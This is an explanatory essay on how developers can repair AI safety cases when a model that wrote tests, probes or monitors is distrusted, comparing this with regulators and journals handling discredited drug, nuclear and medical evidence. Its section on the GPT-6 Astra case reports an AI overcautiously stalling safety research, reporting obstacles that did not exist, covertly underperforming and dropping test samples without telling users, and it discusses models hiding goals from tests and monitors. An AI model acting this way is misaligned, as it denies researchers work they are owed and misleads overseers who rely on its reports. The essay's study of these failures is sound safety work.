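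A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Suppose a developer wants a successor model to review code inside the company. The top claim is that the successor is safe enough for this job, and two other claims support it:

- *The successor has no hidden goals.* The evidence is that it passed a behavioural test, in which it could have tampered with a log while apparently unobserved. A probe (a small program that reads a model's internal activity) found no sign of deception, and staff who read some of its past transcripts found nothing suspicious.
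- *Even with hidden goals, it could do little harm.* The successor can comment on code but can't merge it, and a team of people failed to get harmful changes past the company's other checks.

The argument covers why a model with hidden goals would be unlikely to produce those three findings, and whether the top claim needs both supporting claims or only one. Now suppose the developer stops trusting an older model that wrote the behavioural test and trained the probe.

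### Losing a reason without learning the opposite

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways a reason for a belief can fail. Suppose a wall looks red, so a visitor concludes it is red. If the painter says she painted it white, the visitor has a *rebutting* defeater, which is a reason to believe the opposite. If the visitor notices a red lamp shining on the wall, the visitor has an *undercutting* defeater. The wall may still be red, but its red appearance is no longer evidence that it is.

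Passing a test for hidden goals is evidence that a successor model has none only if a model with such goals would probably have failed. The developer believed this because it trusted the AI that wrote the test. Once that AI is discredited, the successor's result is unchanged, but a model with hidden goals might have passed too.

Investigators may later find a rebutting defeater as well. If a line in the scoring code turned failures into passes, and the corrected score is a failure, they have evidence against the successor itself and a good reason to stop using it. An undercutting defeater alone is a reason to get new evidence, and to stop using the successor if the remaining evidence is too weak.

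### Following the damage through the argument

Tim Kelly and John McDermid, safety engineers at the University of York, described a five-step procedure for repairing a safety case in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (1999). They drew safety cases as diagrams, with lines running from each claim to the claims and evidence that support it.

1. *Recognise the challenge.* Someone has to realise that an event affects the safety case. The people who shut down the distrusted model may not know that another team's safety case cites its test.
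2. *Locate it in the diagram.* The developer marks everything the event affects directly, which here means the behavioural test and the probe. It should also check statements of context, such as "the company's access controls work as documented", in case the distrusted model maintained those controls.
3. *Follow the effects.* From each marked item, the developer moves up to the claim above and asks whether that claim still has enough support. If it doesn't, the developer moves up again. A false statement of context also affects the claims below it, because they were meant to hold only in that context.
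4. *Decide how to respond.* The developer can replace the evidence, narrow the claim, change the system, or stop using it.
5. *Repair the argument.* Each repair is a change in its own right, so the developer then checks what else it has affected.

In the example, the claim about hidden goals loses two of its three findings. The claim about limited harm keeps all its evidence, because people set the permissions and tested the other checks. If limited harm was enough by itself to support the top claim, the top claim survives. If the top claim needed both, the developer has to judge whether the transcript review alone is enough to support the claim about hidden goals. A truth maintenance system could trace the links automatically, but it couldn't judge whether the remaining evidence is enough.

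Step 5 matters a great deal for AI because some repairs destroy good evidence. If the developer retrains the successor, even the tests that people designed and ran will have been done on the earlier version. Narrowing the claim is less disruptive. For example, the successor could continue to review code for the company website, but not code that monitors AI systems or prepares their training data.

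### How much confidence is left?

A rough calculation can help with the judgement in step 3. The *likelihood ratio* of a finding is how many times more likely it would be if the claim were true than if the claim were false. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio for each independent finding gives the new odds. Suppose the developer starts with even odds that the successor has no hidden goals, and gives each of the three findings a ratio of 5.

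| Evidence the developer still counts | Calculation | Odds | Probability of no hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three findings | 1 × 5 × 5 × 5 | 125 to 1 | 99.2% |
| Only the transcript review | 1 × 5 | 5 to 1 | 83.3% |
| Only the transcript review, with a lower ratio | 1 × 2 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |

The last row applies if the transcript review shared a dataset with the other two findings. For example, the distrusted model might have written a collection of examples of deception, which the developer used to build the behavioural test, train the probe, and choose which transcripts people should read. If the collection left out some kind of deception, the test, the probe, and the review would all tend to miss it. The review is then weaker evidence, even though the people reading the transcripts were competent and honest, so the developer lowers the review's ratio from 5 to 2.

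The estimated chance that the successor has hidden goals has risen from 0.8% to 33%, about 42 times as high, although nobody has found anything wrong with it. A rebuttal would raise it further. Suppose the transcript review kept its ratio of 5, but trustworthy replacements for the other two tests both came out against the successor, with ratios of 1/5. The odds that it had no hidden goals would then be 1 to 5, which means an 83.3% chance that it had them.

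The starting odds may need to change too. If the distrusted model was a saboteur and the successor had trained on its data, starting odds of 1 to 1 would be too generous. Starting from 1 to 3, the same weakened transcript review would leave odds of 2 to 3, or 40%. These ratios are judgements, and people could reasonably choose different ones. But the original 125 to 1 was too high even before any evidence was discredited, because it treated three findings based on the same examples as independent.

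### Safety cases that change with the system

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left open when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. Later work describes dynamic or "living" safety cases, which developers revise as the system changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists changes that can invalidate old evidence, including retraining, new data, new tools and changes to the software around a model. It calls for timestamps on evidence and automatic links to earlier versions.

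Some of this updating can be automatic. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) links claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken while a system runs. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. This separates the two kinds of defeater, because a rebuttal increases disbelief while an undercutting defeater increases uncertainty.

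For example, suppose a test report justifies 0.90 belief in a claim, 0.02 disbelief and 0.08 uncertainty. If the developer now gives the report's author only 0.2 trust, a standard rule multiplies belief and disbelief by 0.2 and assigns the rest to uncertainty, which leaves 0.18 belief, 0.004 disbelief and 0.816 uncertainty. Most of the developer's belief has become uncertainty, and its disbelief has not increased.

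The mathematics can handle a discredited source, but someone has to enter the loss of trust. The indicators won't detect it because they measure the running system, and the successor does not change when its developer loses trust in another model. If the distrusted model wrote the monitor that produces an indicator, the indicator could look normal because the monitor is faulty.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which concerns automated vehicles, also relies mainly on evidence from the field, but it adds other reasons to update a safety argument, such as new laws, standards and safety mechanisms. It holds that the argument should always be valid after deployment. A developer can't guarantee this if its evidence may come from a model it later distrusts, because the argument may have been unsound for months by the time the developer finds out.

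### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI came closer to addressing the problem in September 2026, when *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

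Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a safety case whose documentation would cover how the training avoids rewarding bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. A colleague who did not help write the case would write a dissent looking for weaknesses, and the training team would have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, the company would pause every affected run.

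IThome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 訓練安全指导原則* describes a guideline that a company should be able to identify all downstream uses of a misaligned model, such as generating data or scoring answers, so that it can remove the effects of the model's outputs if necessary. Knowing those uses would give the developer a starting point for steps 1 and 2 of Kelly and McDermid's procedure.

Its examples, though, are data and scores used in training. A distrusted model may also have written a test cited in the safety case, analysed the results, or drafted the argument. A broad reading of "downstream uses" would cover these, and losing trust in the author of key evidence could count as a problem that triggers a pause. But the example given of such a problem is a newly discovered security flaw, and neither provision specifies how to reassess claims when the source of their evidence is no longer trusted. OpenAI could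 fix this by requiring the safety case to name the model version used to produce each item of evidence.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, not deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that full implementation would greatly improve on current practice but would still not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move to its next stage.

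### A researcher that held back

That same month, OpenAI disclosed a problem with its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that shows how evidence can lose value without anyone falsifying it. Staff using Astra for safety research had noticed it adding unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. According to IThome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI first noticed the problem on August 20. One project on sabotage by models made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

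OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap. When OpenAI excluded every attempt in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt in its written reasoning, the gap fell to 0.75 percentage points.

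OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. The simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious. Still, IThome reports that OpenAI warned that researchers could wrongly conclude a technique doesn't work. Astra had also dropped some test samples from safety evaluations without clearly telling the user.

Discrediting the model weakens its negative results the most. Suppose a developer asks a model to attack a safeguard, and the model would find a serious hole 80% of the time if there was one. Finding nothing is then 1/0.2 = 5 times as likely for a sound safeguard as for a faulty one. If the model quietly makes less effort and its success rate falls by 40%, to 48%, the ratio drops to 1/0.52, or about 1.9. If the model does find a hole, that result still holds, provided that someone can reproduce the attack.

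The Astra case also shows how one claim in a safety case can undercut another. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an agreement under which Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI systems, will examine four claims about OpenAI's models:

- training did not give them an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not elicit subversion;
- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
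- their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about reasoning, because reviewers who can't recognise subversion will report that none occurred. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that in most of the sessions where OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra holding back, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so, and the monitors raised no alarm. This is a reason to put less weight on a clean record, even though excessive caution isn't subversion.

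### Misleading safety cases without a saboteur

OpenAI found the problem with Astra because work had visibly stalled. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues consider errors that don't disrupt work in this way. They assume that the AIs doing the research are not scheming, and argue that they could still convince their developers that a dangerous successor is safe. The repair procedure would not begin, because nobody would have discredited the source.

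A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, while a *fuzzy* task, such as deciding what a paper implies, doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Alignment research has many of these hard tasks, since researchers can't safely put an advanced model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to measure something else, such as the model's honesty in a test, and judge how much they can infer from the result.

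Errors can enter in two ways. First, an individual result may be wrong. A model trained on human feedback learns to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, may produce more work than people can read carefully, and could eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. Second, an AI may invent a flawed measure of alignment, and the flaw then affects all later work that uses it.

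The conclusion can also be wrong even when every individual result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. Anyone who counts the papers as independent will be far too confident in the conclusion.

Some made-up numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose each paper would come out favourable 90% of the time for a safe model and 45% of the time for a scheming one, a likelihood ratio of 2. Ten independent favourable papers would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers come out favourable whatever the model is like. The combined ratio is

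(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45¹⁰) ≈ 4.1.

Starting from even odds, the developer would believe the model was 99.9% likely to be safe, when the evidence justified about 80%. More papers wouldn't solve this, because if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, no number of papers based on it can multiply the odds by more than 10.

A developer could try to map these connections. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which represent how probabilities depend on one another and which some safety engineers already use. But people can only map the connections they know about. Asking an AI to choose a few key papers would make the job easier, but the developer would have to trust the AI's choice.

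#### Why running the tests again doesn't help

Repeating a test can reveal a lucky result, a faulty run or a falsified score, but not that the test measures the wrong thing, even if a different team runs the same code. If the successor can tell from a test file's name that it is being tested, it will recognize the repeat too and pass again. The ten papers could all replicate and still share a false assumption.

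Finding such errors requires a test that doesn't rely on the same assumption, or a case where researchers already know the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having AI systems continue completed research projects too recent for them to have seen, then comparing the systems' conclusions with the original ones. They also propose hiding errors in a collection of papers to see which errors a review process catches. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs without warning, but its author now thinks this plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

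The evidence that AI can do alignment research well comes mainly from measurable tasks, such as those in Anthropic's August experiment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on that experiment, acknowledges that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that its benchmarks are only a proxy for model behavior in deployment.

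#### Can iteration correct the errors?

The best reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that science has always had this problem and has usually recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. An AI developer could similarly release each model to a few users under close supervision, find out what its tests had missed, and correct those tests before building anything much more powerful.

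OpenAI did something like this with the long-running model that it paused and later restored. Limited internal use exposed failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Astra's problem was also found through use, so nobody had to predict either fault.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that iteration corrects errors in most fields. They object that in alignment, an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people would notice a serious error while they could still reverse it. Current models often reveal their misbehaviour in their reasoning or through obvious actions, which supports relying on iteration. But a model that behaved well until it had enough power to resist correction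 would produce no useful early failures.

For now, limited use looks like a better check than more runs of the same tests. But it can't justify deploying a model whose first serious failure might be irreversible. The paper also presents an argument without measuring or estimating how many undetected errors alignment research contains.

### A hundred drugs with doubtful tests

Regulators have had to decide what to do with products already in use when the evidence for them is discredited. In July 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it could not rely on laboratory tests that Cetero Research, a company that tested drugs for manufacturers, had carried out in Houston between April 2005 and June 2010. Many of the tests were for generic drugs and measured how much of the drug reached volunteers' blood, to show that the copy worked like the original.

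Inspections and Cetero's own inquiry had found at least 1,900 instances in which the technicians named in the records were not at the laboratory when the work supposedly took place. This removed the reason for believing the measurements, though it didn't show that any generic drug failed to match the original. The FDA told drug companies to identify the affected studies and either repeat them or confirm the results, for instance by having another laboratory reanalyse the stored samples. It later relaxed this requirement for studies from the end of the period.

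ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2013 that about 100 drugs, mostly generics, had reached the market based at least partly on Cetero's tests. The FDA let them stay on sale while companies redid the work, because it had seen no sign that any of them was unsafe or ineffective and considered the risk low. It also declined to name the drugs, so doctors and patients couldn't decide for themselves whether to use them.

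A lack of reported harm is fairly weak evidence here. If a generic delivered somewhat too little of a drug, a doctor might think the patient's illness had got worse. An AI developer that keeps a successor in use because nothing has gone wrong could miss harm in the same way, particularly if the distrusted model wrote the monitoring code. The stored blood samples are a better precedent, because a developer that has saved a successor's original answers can have people score them again, although this won't help if the questions were bad.

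### Forged steel with doubtful papers

In spring 2016 Areva told the French nuclear regulator, ASN, about irregularities in roughly 400 manufacturing files from its forge at Le Creusot. The files went back to 1965, and about 50 concerned parts in French reactors then in operation. Some files contained altered, inconsistent or missing test results, but as with Cetero, this didn't prove that the parts themselves were defective.

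Areva and EDF, which operates the reactors, assessed the known irregularities part by part, and ASN let most reactors keep running on the grounds that the parts were still strong enough. The main exception was Fessenheim 2. The forge had made part of one of the reactor's steam generators differently from how the approved documents described, so ASN suspended the generator's certificate in July 2016. The reactor didn't restart until spring 2018, after further tests and calculations.

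The first 400 files carried a special mark, and ASN had the search extended to unmarked ones. In 2017 it required EDF to finish reviewing the files for Creusot parts in all its reactors by the end of 2018. The reactors could operate during the review, but EDF had to submit the results for each one before restarting it after a refuelling stop.

At Flamanville, where EDF was building a new reactor, the problem was in the steel itself. Tests found about 0.30% carbon in parts of the vessel's head, above the limit of 0.22%, and too much carbon can make steel less tough. This was closer to a rebutting defeater, since it was evidence that the steel did not meet its specification. ASN still judged the vessel fit for use in October 2017, after tests on similar parts, but required extra inspections of it. Nobody had shown that the same inspections could be done on the lid, so ASN required EDF to replace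 the lid by the end of 2024, a deadline it later extended.

An AI developer would find it harder to replace discredited evidence than ASN did. Engineers can cut up a similar piece of steel and measure how much force it withstands, but a model may behave differently when it is being tested. The developer could still copy the restart rule. It could let a successor continue the limited work for which there is still good evidence that its containment is adequate, but require new evidence to replace the distrusted model's before giving the successor more access or using it to train another model.

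## How have scientific fields undone work built on fabricated results?

ASN could keep a reactor shut until EDF had reviewed its files, but nobody has that kind of authority over the scientific literature. When editors learn that a paper is unreliable, they can at most *retract* it, by publishing a notice that readers should no longer rely on it. The paper normally stays online, labeled as retracted.

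Retracting a paper doesn't correct the studies that built on it, the *systematic reviews* that combined it with other studies of the same question, or the *guidelines* that tell doctors how to act on those reviews. Other authors, editors and medical societies are responsible for those, and each of them has to notice the retraction and decide what to do. Retraction is also only a rough guide to accuracy. Journals retract some papers for reasons unrelated to the data, and a paper that hasn't been retracted may be one that nobody has investigated.

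### Taking seven trials out of an average

Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, was a leading authority on hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that doctors gave to patients who had lost blood or were in shock. In February 2011 a state medical association told journals that 88 of his papers lacked ethical approval, and the editors of 18 journals announced that they would retract them, according to *Fate of Articles That Warranted Retraction Due to Ethical Concerns*. His former hospital later reported that it could not find patient records for most of his studies and had found evidence of fraud in the records that did exist.

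Zarychanski's *Renal outcomes and mortality following hydroxyethyl starch resuscitation of critically ill patients* had already used seven of Boldt's trials in a *meta-analysis*, a weighted average of the results of many trials. After the first Boldt retraction, the journal that had published the meta-analysis added a warning to its title, advising "extreme caution" until the authors had redone it. The new version, *Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury* (Zarychanski, Abou-Setta and colleagues, 2013), came out in February 2013 and calculated the risk of death with and without the seven trials. A risk ratio of 1.07 means that 7% more patients died with starch than with other fluids.

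| Trials counted | Patients | Risk ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,880 | 1.07 | 1.00 to 1.14 |
| Without Boldt's seven | 10,290 | 1.09 | 1.02 to 1.17 |

The average barely moved because Boldt's patients made up only about 5% of the total. But the first interval just reaches 1.00, which would mean no effect, and the second does not. Without Boldt's trials, starch was associated with about one extra death for every 66 patients and with 27% more kidney failure. Neither calculation showed any benefit, so doctors had reason to avoid starch either way. Correcting the analysis was easy largely because two big independent trials published in 2012 supplied most of the remaining patients.

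No journal had retracted the seven trials. MDedge reported that they dated from before 1999, which was as far back as the misconduct investigation went. Zarychanski and colleagues excluded them because of who had run them. Excluding only retracted papers would have left all seven in the analysis.

The retractions took much longer. A publisher told Retraction Watch in *The new retraction record holder is a German anesthesiologist, with 184* (2023) that its journal had retracted nine of Boldt's papers in 2011 and three review articles in 2020, but left others alone because it could not confirm the allegations. The University of Giessen, where Boldt had worked earlier, then recommended retracting every article for which he was responsible, which in effect put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to keep one. His total number of retractions has since reached 240. According to Retraction Watch's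 *Now, 240*, one 2009 paper in the latest batch had received 62 of its 72 citations since 2011.

### A guideline that outlived its evidence

Boldt's trials were a small part of the evidence on starch. Don Poldermans, a heart researcher at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, produced most of the evidence for giving patients beta-blockers, which slow the heart, shortly before surgery. His DECREASE trials seemed to show that the treatment prevented deaths. He also chaired the task force behind the European Society of Cardiology's 2009 guideline, which gave the treatment the guideline's highest level of recommendation for patients with heart disease having high-risk operations.

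Erasmus dismissed Poldermans in November 2011. Its investigators concluded that the data for one DECREASE study were fictitious and could not find the records needed to check several others. Poldermans accepted responsibility for missing consent forms but denied fraud, according to CardioExchange's *Erasmus Medical Center Releases Final Report on Cardiovascular Research Scandal* (2012). He said water had damaged some files and the hospital had thrown others away. The inquiry went back only ten years, so it did not cover the influential first trial, published in 1999.

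Cole and Francis (2014) report in *Perioperative β blockade* that nine trials, with 10,529 patients, remained after their group removed the DECREASE trials. Of the patients who started beta-blockers, 162 died, compared with 129 in the equally large placebo group. The risk of death was 27% higher with beta-blockers (confidence interval 1% to 60%). The two DECREASE trials that measured deaths had shown them falling by more than half. The group estimated that dropping the recommendation to start beta-blockers could prevent up to 10,000 deaths a year in Britain, as MDedge reported. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes that every patient who died after a riskier operation had started the drug beforehand.

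The society objected in *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* that one large trial dominated the new average and had used high doses immediately before surgery, which the guideline did not recommend. The objection had some merit, because nearly every trial outside DECREASE had started the drug within a day of the operation. Removing DECREASE therefore left very little evidence about starting earlier with a low dose. But that lack of evidence was also a good reason to recommend the treatment less strongly.

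The society decided in October 2012 to revise the guideline, according to its *ESC Statement*. In August 2013 it joined two American societies in advising doctors not to start beta-blockers routinely, and a copy of the *Guidelines for pre-operative cardiac risk assessment and perioperative cardiac management* (2009) has that advice attached as a warning. The formal recommendation remained in effect until July 31, 2014. The new version, which the society summarised in *2014 ESC/ESA Guidelines on non-cardiac surgery* (2014), no longer recommends the drugs before low- or intermediate-risk surgery, but allows doctors to consider them for some patients facing high-risk operations.

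That was 33 months after the dismissal, partly because each institution could point to another. The society noted that only one of Poldermans's papers had been retracted, so the standing of his main trial remained uncertain. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published that trial, added an editor's note referring readers to the Dutch investigation. According to a report relayed by Knight Science Journalism, the investigators had found troubling departures from the trial protocol but no hard evidence of falsified data. A different journal attached an expression of concern to a 2001 DECREASE paper in September 2014, according to Retraction Watch's *"Wide differences in the memories" prompt expression of concern for Poldermans paper* (2014). An AI company could have the same problem if its safety team waits for the investigators to condemn a test while the investigators assume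 the safety team has stopped using it.

### Patients already on the treatment

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University announced a way to choose cancer drugs based on the activity of a tumour's genes. They compared laboratory-grown cancer cells that were sensitive to a drug with ones that were resistant, and picked out the genes whose activity differed. If a patient's tumour resembled the sensitive cells, the drug ought to work. By 2008 Duke was running three trials that used these gene signatures to choose patients' chemotherapy.

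Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, who analysed this kind of data at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, tried to reproduce the signatures because doctors there wanted to use them. Much of the raw data was public, but the description of the method was too vague to follow, so they worked backwards from the published results to infer what the Duke team had done, an approach they called forensic bioinformatics.

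Several gene lists were off by one row, so that each entry named the neighbour of the gene the software had selected. Some reported genes did not come from the software. For some drugs, the labels for sensitive and resistant cells were reversed, which could have steered patients towards the drug least likely to help them.

Baggerly and Coombes published their first criticisms in November 2007. Potti and Nevins replied that they had corrected some clerical errors and that the method still worked. Duke suspended enrolment in the trials in October 2009, after a fuller critique appeared, and asked outside experts to review the method. But Duke didn't give them Baggerly's newest objections, and they worked largely with material from the laboratory under suspicion. The experts were satisfied, and the trials resumed in early 2010.

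In July 2010 the newsletter *The Cancer Letter* reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. Duke suspended the trials again and closed them that November. Nevins went back to the original data, found that somebody had altered it, and began retracting the papers. In 2015 federal investigators found that Potti had included false data in his research. He neither admitted nor denied the finding.

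A false line on a CV had no bearing on whether the gene lists were right, and the errors in the lists had been public for almost three years. Duke apparently found it easier to dismiss criticism of the work while it still trusted the person who did it. An AI developer may also dismiss criticism of a model's work if it has come to rely on the model. Reviewers should therefore get the data directly from where the company stores it, along with everything the critics have written.

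### Sorting a whole career

Duke could stop the immediate danger by closing three trials. But when all of a researcher's work is in doubt, someone has to review it and decide what can stay.

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, published striking results from 2000 onwards on transistors made from organic materials and single molecules. In spring 2002, other physicists noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments matched, including the random noise. Bell Labs appointed a committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, which reported that September. It sorted 24 allegations into reused or substituted data, results too precise to be real, and results that contradicted known physics.

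The committee asked for the original data, but Schön had kept no proper notebooks and had deleted most of his files. It found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases. Two others had no clear connection with a publication, and it considered the remaining six troubling but unproven. The committee was judging only whether Schön had committed misconduct, so other laboratories had to find out whether any of the physics was right.

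Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, invented data for more than a decade and gave some of it to students and colleagues to analyse. Junior researchers reported him in 2011. Three committees, one for each university where he had worked, examined his publications. They used his admissions, the surviving data and his co-authors' accounts of how the data had reached them, and tested for patterns that real participants would be very unlikely to produce. Their final report, in November 2012, established fraud in 55 publications and found evidence of fraud, but did not establish it, in ten older ones. The committees published the status of each paper, so anyone who had cited Stapel could look it up.

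Both investigations cleared the co-authors of fabrication. However, Beasley's committee questioned whether Schön's senior colleague had been sceptical enough, and the Dutch committees criticised careless methods among Stapel's collaborators and in the wider field. Ten doctoral dissertations contained Stapel's invented data. The students kept their degrees but lost publications they needed for their careers. According to Yee's *Dutch "Lord of the Data" forged dozens of studies*, an interim report had advised the universities to consider whether to pursue criminal charges, partly because of possible harm to his students.

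An AI developer would need a category for work that investigators can neither condemn nor clear, like the six unproven allegations. It should also give staff time to redo research that used the distrusted model's data. The people best placed to notice a problem with that data are often those whose own results depend on it, and they are more likely to speak up if they won't lose a year's work by doing so.

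### How much stays in place

In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (the VITALITY study), Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) searched for everything that had cited 1,330 retracted clinical trials. They found that 312 of the trials had been included in 847 systematic reviews. They could reproduce 3,902 of the meta-analyses in those reviews, and reran each one without the retracted trials.

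When Xu and colleagues removed retracted trials from meta-analyses, the estimated effect changed direction in 8.4% of cases, and its size changed by more than half in 15.7%. Results gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. One meta-analysis of 19 trials had found that the anti-nausea drug droperidol worked less well than granisetron. Only three of those trials remained after the retracted ones were removed, and they showed no clear difference between the drugs. In 5% of the meta-analyses originally eligible for the study, every trial had been retracted.

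These percentages are better read as a measure of how much the conclusions depended on the retracted trials, whether or not those trials were accurate. They don't show how many of the retracted results were false, because removing a sound trial from a small meta-analysis can also change the answer, and Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials for comparison. Significance changed about as often for trials retracted over data problems (15.7% of cases) as for those retracted for other reasons (16.0%).

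Xu and colleagues also found 157 guidelines and similar documents that drew on 68 reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had seriously distorted. These documents did not necessarily all make wrong recommendations. For instance, the guideline listed for the droperidol comparison did not use that result. But in many cases somebody would have to read the guideline to find out whether it was affected, and few people seem to do so.

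Reviews that rely on unsound trials are rarely corrected. Only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. Avenell and colleagues (2019) traced 12 trial reports affected by misconduct to 68 reviews, guidelines and later trials. They judged that 13 guidelines and reviews would probably reach different findings without those reports, but by 2018 only one of the 68 appeared to have been reassessed. Even after another team alerted people whose reviews cited retracted trials, 89% of those reviews were still uncorrected a year later.

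New work also continues to rely on retracted papers. In VITALITY, 38% of the reviews were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider reported in 2021 that only about 5% of passages citing a biomedical paper after its retraction acknowledged the retraction. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* describes an analysis of 172 clinical trial papers, which found that neither retractions nor milder warnings had much effect on citations.

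Raw citation counts can make the continued citation of retracted papers look worse than it is. *Self-correction in science* gives the example of a paper with 232 citations before its retraction in 2007 and 1,192 afterwards. But the first count covers two years and the second covers 15, so citations fell from about 116 a year to about 79. The retraction may have reduced citations, though clearly not by enough.

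For an AI developer, marking a distrusted model's dataset as withdrawn would be like retracting a paper. Engineers could keep using copies they had already made, and a new project might pick up a cleaned version under another name. The developer would be more effective if it made its training software refuse any file whose hash is on a list of withdrawn items, and assigned a named person to check everything built from those items.

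### Screening before anyone proves misconduct

Waiting for retractions also misses papers that should be retracted but haven't been, which BMJ Group's *Beyond retractions* describes as most of the problem. Reviewers have therefore begun to screen trials themselves. Mol, Lai and colleagues proposed one screening tool in *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)*.

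A newer tool is INSPECT-SR, which researchers at the University of Manchester developed with Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews. According to Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence*, it has 21 checks. They cover notices published after the trial, how the researchers ran and registered it, its text and figures, and its results. A reviewer can judge a trial too doubtful to include without showing that anyone cheated. The tool is available, and its developers submitted it for Cochrane's formal endorsement in 2025.

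Its developers first tried 72 checks on trials from 50 Cochrane reviews. Many of the checks were hard to understand or carry out, and may have made reviewers suspicious of good trials. The results also did not appear related to standard ratings of a trial's risk of bias. That makes sense, because those ratings mostly assess the trial as reported, and someone who invents a trial can report excellent methods. Grading a distrusted model's work on the methods described in its write-ups would have the same weakness.

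### Which corrections were fastest?

After serious doubts became public or an institution acted on them, the main correction took much longer in some cases than in others.

| Case | From | To | Time | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schön | Suspicious graphs, May 2002 | Committee's report, September 2002 | 4 months | Six troubling allegations without proof |
| Stapel | Suspension, September 2011 | Final report, November 2012 | 14 months | Work by others that cited him |
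| Boldt | List of 88 papers, February 2011 | New starch analysis, February 2013 | 24 months | More than 100 further retractions |
| Poldermans | Dismissal, November 2011 | New guideline, August 2014 | 33 months | Main trial unretracted, with an editor's note |
| Potti | First published critique, November 2007 | Trials closed, November 2010 | 36 months | Most of the retractions |

The cases are timed from starting points that aren't quite comparable. Potti's looks slowest because its timing starts with criticism from outsiders. After Duke itself lost confidence in him in July 2010, the case took only four months. Schön's committee was fast partly because it had a short list of specific allegations, whereas Stapel's committees had to examine his whole career.

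Raw data helped most in finding errors. Baggerly and Coombes had the underlying measurements, so they could show exactly which rows had shifted, while the investigators in Rotterdam could not settle what had happened in trials whose files were missing. Independent trials helped most in replacing the results. It also helped when the list of affected work was short. Duke had three trials to close, and Zarychanski knew which seven studies to remove.

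Much of the delay came from waiting for proof of guilt. A warning like the one on Zarychanski's first meta-analysis can be added quickly and without accusing anyone. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, from a project in which psychologists publicly withdrew confidence in their own findings, similarly suggests a separate label for papers that authors withdraw voluntarily, because people associate retraction with fraud. Journals can also act quickly when they choose to. The *BMJ* published a stem cell trial on October 29, 2025, attached an expression of concern two weeks later, and has since retracted it, according to BMJ Group's *The BMJ retracts stem cell trial*.

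An AI developer has a large advantage over these fields because it controls both the original work and most of what people inside the company have built on it. It doesn't need 18 editors to agree. It loses this advantage for anything it has published.

### Doesn't science correct itself anyway?

Many scientists would say that false results don't need to be tracked down this thoroughly, because other researchers try to build on them, fail, and move on. If so, a developer could leave a distrusted model's findings in place and drop the ones that stop working.

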